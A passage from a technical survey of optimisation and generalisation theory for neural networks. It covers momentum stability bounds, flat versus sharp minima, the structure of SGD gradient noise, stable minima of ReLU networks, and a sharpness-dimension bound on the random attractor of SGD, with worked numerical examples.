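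| Lei and colleagues | Heavy ball or Nesterov, constant β, small η, random examples | Non-negative, convex, smooth | Average over datasets | SGD's bound times at most order (1 − β)^(−3/2) |

These results are compatible because the exponential example needs β close to 1 together with a learning rate that the 2026 theorem does not allow. If β rises like 1 − 3/k, the theorem's condition requires η to be below order 1/(LT²). Lei and colleagues also prove a separate polynomial bound for Nesterov's method with any momentum schedule, but they derive it from how far a run can move from its starting point, and after one pass through the data the bound's explicit factor no longer shrinks as n grows.

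The linear example agrees with the theorem's long-run behaviour, since both depend on momentum mainly through α. In the coin-flip problem above, the true gap for heavy ball is also close to αT/n, so raising β at fixed η widens the gap there by as much as raising the learning rate of plain SGD would. These results do not cover the large effective learning rates at which momentum helps in practice. At β = 0.9, the 2026 theorem allows α only up to about 0.025/L.

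Lei and colleagues tested their bounds with logistic regression on eight datasets of between 2,000 and 581,012 examples. They trained on 80% of each dataset, changed one example, trained again from the same starting point, and repeated this 100 times per setting. For both heavy ball and Nesterov's method, the distance between the runs grew with the learning rate, varied from 0.001 to 0.1 at β = 0.9, and with β, varied from 0 to 0.99 at a learning rate of 0.01. Raising β over that range also raises the effective learning rate α from 0.01 to 1, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

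## Bounding the generalisation gap by where training settles

Comparing two runs bounds the generalisation gap without using any information about the minimum that SGD reaches. A popular explanation of good test error instead relies on the minimum, claiming that a large learning rate η leads to a flat minimum and that models at flat minima predict new data well. Linear stability supports part of the first claim, because gradient descent can stay only at minima whose sharpness is at most 2/η, but it does not imply that training ends at a minimum flatter than this limit requires. The second claim needs assumptions about the network and the loss.

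### The same predictions at different sharpness

In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected that sharpness depends on both the function and the weights that represent it. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply the weights into such a unit by c > 0 and divide the weights out of it by c, the network's predictions stay the same but the sharpness changes.

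The loss (1 − uv)² shows the effect. On the curve uv = 1, where the fit is perfect, the sharpness is 2(u² + v²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). With η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle at the first point but not the second, because the sharpness must not exceed 2/η = 20.

A sharp minimum can therefore predict as well as a flat one. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (Qiao and Wang, 2025) points out that this does not show that a flat minimum can predict badly. Rescaling can raise the sharpness without limit but cannot make it arbitrarily small, and in the example no point on the curve has a sharpness below 4.

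### Gradient noise and curvature

The usual argument that SGD moves towards flat minima is that mini-batch gradients vary most along the directions of highest curvature, so their noise raises the loss more in a sharp valley than in a flat one. Theorists have often assumed that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian. For cross-entropy, this holds near a minimum if the model's probabilities equal the true probabilities of the labels. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, object that the training labels are fixed, so the model would have to give each of them probability 1, which requires infinite weights.

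They measured the relationship in small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one fully connected layer of about 2,500 weights, they compared noise variance and curvature along the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian. The variance grew as a power of the curvature. Across datasets and architectures, the fitted power ranged from 1.08 to 1.51 for cross-entropy and from 0.96 to 1.12 for squared error. At a power of 1.5, a direction with 100 times the curvature has 1,000 times the noise variance.

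Zhang and colleagues treat replacing one example with another of the same class as a small change to the layer's weights. The difference between the two gradients is then roughly the example's Hessian times that change, so the noise covariance depends on the average of the squared per-example Hessians, while the Hessian of the loss is their plain average. This puts the power relating the covariance to the Hessian between 1 and 2. It exceeds 1 when the examples with the largest curvature also align best with the leading directions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the largest curvatures with their mean, the power for cross-entropy fell towards 1, and the results for squared error hardly changed.

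On a quadratic with small η, noise of variance σ² adds about ησ²/4 to the loss. If σ² grows as the curvature to the power 1.5, quadrupling the curvature multiplies this added loss by eight. But the fits compare directions at one trained solution, and the noise level may differ between solutions, so the fits make a drift towards flatter minima plausible but do not measure it.

### A model in which less noise means more sharpness

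*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solves a case in which the minimum with the least gradient noise can be very sharp. The network is a product of weight matrices that learns a linear map from data with noisy labels. The analysis starts from the known result that, at small learning rates η, SGD approximately minimises the loss plus η/4 times the mean squared mini-batch gradient. As η goes to zero, this selects, from the weights that reproduce the linear map exactly, those with the smallest mean squared mini-batch gradient.

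Take two layers, two inputs of variance 1 and two outputs, and let the map be the identity, so that W₂W₁ = I. Let the label noise have variance 1 on the first output and s² on the second. Xu and colleagues measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which here is 2‖W₁‖² + 2‖W₂‖², where each norm squared is a sum of squared entries. For one example per batch, the mean squared gradient is

(1 + s²)‖W₁‖² + 2(‖first row of W₂‖² + s²‖second row of W₂‖²).

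| Noise variance s² | Hessian trace where gradient noise is smallest | Hessian trace at the flattest minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 100 | 18.7 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 146 | 8 |

Noise in either output disturbs the gradient of W₂ in proportion to the size of W₁, so the least noisy solution has a small W₁, which requires a larger W₂. W₂ grows mainly in the row for the clean output, where large weights add little noise but as much sharpness as anywhere else.

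SGD reaches the flattest minimum in this model exactly when the label noise is the same in every output direction, which is always true if there is only one output. The final sharpness doesn't depend on the starting point, so sharpness increases during training if it starts low and decreases if it starts high.

Xu and colleagues also trained multilayer, recurrent and transformer networks, and found that sharpness rose as the label noise became more uneven. When they switched from SGD to gradient descent in the linear network, the sharpness stopped rising. Their theory covers only small learning rates and does not describe the edge of stability.

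### A network for which flatness limits overfitting

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, prove the step from flatness to good predictions for two-layer ReLU networks with one input and squared error. Such a network computes a piecewise linear function h(x), and the integral of |h″| is the total of the absolute slope changes at its kinks. Let the inputs lie in [−R, R] with R ≥ 1, and let f be the training loss, here half the mean squared error. If the sharpness is at most 2/η, then

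∫|h″(x)|g(x)dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + R√(2f).

The weight g(x) depends on the training inputs. With X drawn at random from them, it is the smaller of

P(X < x)² · E[x − X | X < x] · √(1 + E[X | X < x]²)

and the same expression for the inputs to the right of x. For inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1], g is 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at x = 0.9. With a perfect fit and η = 0.1, the right-hand side is 9.5. A kink at the centre can then change the slope by at most 68, but one at 0.9 could change it by 55,000. At η = 0.5, the limit at the centre falls to about 11.

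The proof splits the Hessian of the training loss into two parts. The first is the average of ∇h∇hᵀ over the examples, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is at least 1 + 2∫|h″|g. The second part contains the errors on the training examples and can lower this eigenvalue by at most 2R√(2f). Since the sharpness is at most 2/η, rearranging gives the theorem. The argument doesn't depend on the path of training, so it covers every point of low sharpness where the loss is twice differentiable, however many neurons the network has.

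The theorem also shows why a large learning rate prevents memorising noise. Suppose the true function is zero, so the labels at n evenly spaced inputs are pure noise of standard deviation σ. Neighbouring labels differ by about σ over a distance of about 2R/n, so a function through all of them has slopes of order σn that change at about n places. The integral is then of order σn², and gradient descent can stay at such a fit only if η is of order 1/n² or smaller.

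To bound the generalisation gap, Qiao and colleagues restrict attention to an interval where g stays above a fixed constant. For uniformly distributed inputs, the middle two-thirds will do. If the labels and predictions are at most D in size, the gap there is, up to logarithms and constants, at most

D^(9/5) · (R(1/η − ½ + 2RD)/n²)^(1/5).

With R = D = 1, raising η from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers this by about a third. Halving it by adding data takes nearly six times as many examples.

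A second theorem bounds the mean squared distance to the true function in the same interval by order n^(−4/5), which is the best possible rate for functions whose slope has bounded total variation. Networks that behave like kernel methods cannot achieve a better rate than n^(−2/3) in the worst case. The theorem assumes that the weights are bounded and that the network fits the training data at least as well as the true function does. Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent finds such a network. When η is very large it can't, because no function that satisfies the sharpness limit is close enough to the true function.

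### More inputs and other losses

With d inputs instead of one, *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gap of flat solutions still vanishes, but only at the rate n^(−1/(2d+2)). It also proves that for the hardest target functions the error cannot fall faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). At that rate, halving the error takes 45 times as much data for d = 10 and 47 million times as much for d = 50. Solutions with small weights, which weight decay encourages, do not have this problem.

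This happens because the limit is weak near the edge of the data. In high dimensions, a ReLU unit can easily be active on only a few outlying examples, so its weights can be large with little effect on the average curvature. Liang and colleagues observed such units in networks trained at a large learning rate. In one simulation, a network like this had a mean squared error of 1.105, compared with 0.055 for one trained with a penalty on the squared weights.

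The implication from flatness to generalisation fails for logistic loss. Qiao and Wang take n evenly spaced inputs with arbitrary labels of ±1 and construct a one-input network whose output at each training input has the correct sign and size M. Its sharpness is at most a constant times (n²M + 1)e^(−M). For n = 100, this expression is 4.5 at M = 10 and 0.0004 at M = 20. The loss therefore becomes flatter as the network's outputs grow, even if the labels are pure noise. They recover guarantees for networks with bounded weights, and for the range of inputs between the outermost points where the predictions remain uncertain. The second guarantee assumes that the expected loss already approaches its best value as n grows.

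### The random attractor

All these results describe a single parameter vector, but SGD keeps moving at the edge of stability or under persistent noise. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore bounds the worst generalisation gap over the whole set of parameters in which training settles.

Like Chemnitz and Engel, they treat SGD as a random dynamical system. Let ω be a sequence of mini-batches that extends infinitely into the past and the future. For a given ω, every step is a deterministic map. Suppose runs start from every point of a bounded region at some past time and all use the mini-batches in ω. As the starting time moves further back, their present positions approach a set A(ω), called the random pullback attractor. This set exists if all runs eventually enter some bounded region.

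In the two-example problem at η = 0.1, runs that use the same mini-batches merge, so the attractor is a single point that moves at each step. When steps stretch some directions and shrink others, the attractor can be a larger set, often a fractal whose dimension is not a whole number.

### The sharpness dimension

The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the one-step matrix I − ηH, with H the mini-batch Hessian, are the factors by which a step stretches or shrinks small displacements along perpendicular directions. Tuci and colleagues define

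rₖ = E[sup ln σₖ],

where the supremum is over all points of the attractor and the average is over ω. A direction of curvature α contributes ln|1 − ηα|, which is positive if α is above 2/η or below zero.

Let j be the largest index for which r₁ + … + rⱼ is at least zero. If j is below the number of parameters, the sharpness dimension is

j + (r₁ + … + rⱼ)/|rⱼ₊₁|.

The dimension is zero if r₁ is negative, and equals the number of parameters if the running sum never becomes negative. For example, with three parameters and values 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4, the running sums are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2, so j = 2 and the dimension is 2 + 0.2/0.4 = 2.5. In this case, lengths grow by up to 35% per step and areas by up to 22%, while volumes shrink by at least 18%.

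The formula comes from counting the small balls needed to cover the attractor. One step turns each ball into an approximate ellipsoid. In the example, covering the ellipsoids with balls whose radius is e^(−0.4) times the old one takes about e^(0.3 − 0.1 + 2·0.4) = e times as many balls. The logarithm of the number of balls therefore grows 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast as the logarithm of the radius falls.

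Most Hessian eigenvalues of a large network are close to zero, and the corresponding directions can make the dimension very large. If the only unstable direction has r = 0.5 and all the others have r = −0.0001, it takes 5,000 of the others to bring the sum to zero, so the dimension is 5,001.

The sharpness dimension is an upper bound on the dimension of the attractor, and it can be far too high because it is computed from single steps. Suppose two mini-batches are equally likely. One has curvature 3 along u and 0.75 along v, and the other has these values swapped. At η = 1, each step doubles displacements along one direction and quarters those along the other, so r₁ = 0.69, r₂ = −1.39 and the sharpness dimension is 1.5. Over many steps, though, displacements shrink along both directions, all runs merge, and the attractor is a single point.

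### The bound and its assumptions

Let the loss of every example lie between 0 and B and have slope at most G in the parameters. With probability at least 1 − ζ − ε over the data and the mini-batches, the largest generalisation gap on the attractor is at most

2Gδ + 2B√(4 dim · ln(1/δ)/n) + (I + ln(1/ζ))/√n + CB²/√n,

where dim is the sharpness dimension. The four terms arise as follows:

- **Resolution, 2Gδ.** The proof covers the attractor with balls of radius δ and replaces each point by a nearby centre. The bound holds for every δ below some threshold, which depends on n and ε and has no explicit value.
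- **Dimension.** This is the price of controlling the gap at all the centres at once. Their number grows like δ raised to the power −dim.
- **Dependence on the data.** The mutual-information term I measures how much the attractor reveals about the training set. If the n labels are fair coin flips and the attractor reveals all of them, I is at least n ln 2, and I/√n grows with n.
- **A remainder.** C is an unspecified constant.

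The theorem also requires that the update be twice differentiable with an invertible Jacobian on the attractor, and that the running sum of the rₖ become negative at some point. The bounded-distortion assumption is harder to check. It requires that, over many steps, volumes grow at the same exponential rate from every point of the attractor. A second theorem replaces I with the assumption that the whole attractor is algorithmically stable.

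The generalisation gap cannot exceed B, so the bound is useful only if its dimension term is below B. With δ = 0.01 and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, this requires a dimension below about 814. In the second theorem, if the stability constant is 1/n, the dimension has to be at most 18.

### What the experiments measured

Tuci and colleagues tested whether the sharpness dimension ranks training runs in the same order as the generalisation gap, but did not compute the bound itself. Their main statistic was Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs of runs that two quantities order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. They estimated the dimension from mini-batch Hessians at a single parameter vector near the end of training, rather than searching the attractor for the largest singular values.

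The competing measures included the sharpness, the trace of the Hessian and two summaries of the training path's shape. One, the persistent-homology dimension, estimates the path's fractal dimension. The other, the lifetime sum, adds up the scales at which clusters of the path's points merge.

| Network and task | Runs | Sharpness dimension | Rival measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 12,960 weights, MNIST | 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size | Highest correlation with the gap | Homology dimensions failed; lifetime sums were weak; r₁ alone was weakly negative |
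| 5 layers, 278,800 weights, MNIST | 25 combinations | Highest over all runs together | Homology dimension of the last 5,000 steps did slightly better with one setting varied at a time |
| 2 layers, addition modulo 97 | 100 checkpoints in each run | Comparable or better | Lifetime sums were about as good; trace and sharpness did worse in one configuration |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, WikiText-2 | 25 combinations each for SGD with and without momentum, 36 for AdamW | Most consistently positive | Path measures helped in some settings; sharpness was strongly negative under AdamW |

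The arithmetic task shows grokking, in which test accuracy rises suddenly long after the network has fitted the training data. The networks trained on 40% of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers. In one run with a three-layer network, the other measures only fell, but the sharpness dimension rose while test accuracy improved slowly, fell sharply when accuracy jumped, and rose again once accuracy reached 100%.

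The theory does not cover several of the experiments. The MNIST networks use ReLU units, so their updates are not twice differentiable. Tuci and colleagues leave the extension to adaptive optimisers such as AdamW for future work. The 25 runs in a grid differ only in learning rate and batch size, which could affect the gap and the dimension separately.

The results support using the sharpness dimension to rank runs, but they do not show that the bound is numerically informative. Kendall's coefficient would be the same if every dimension were a hundred times larger. Even if each of WikiText-2's roughly two million training tokens counted as an independent example, the dimension term for GPT-2 would be below B only if the dimension were under about 27,000, or 0.02% of the number of weights.
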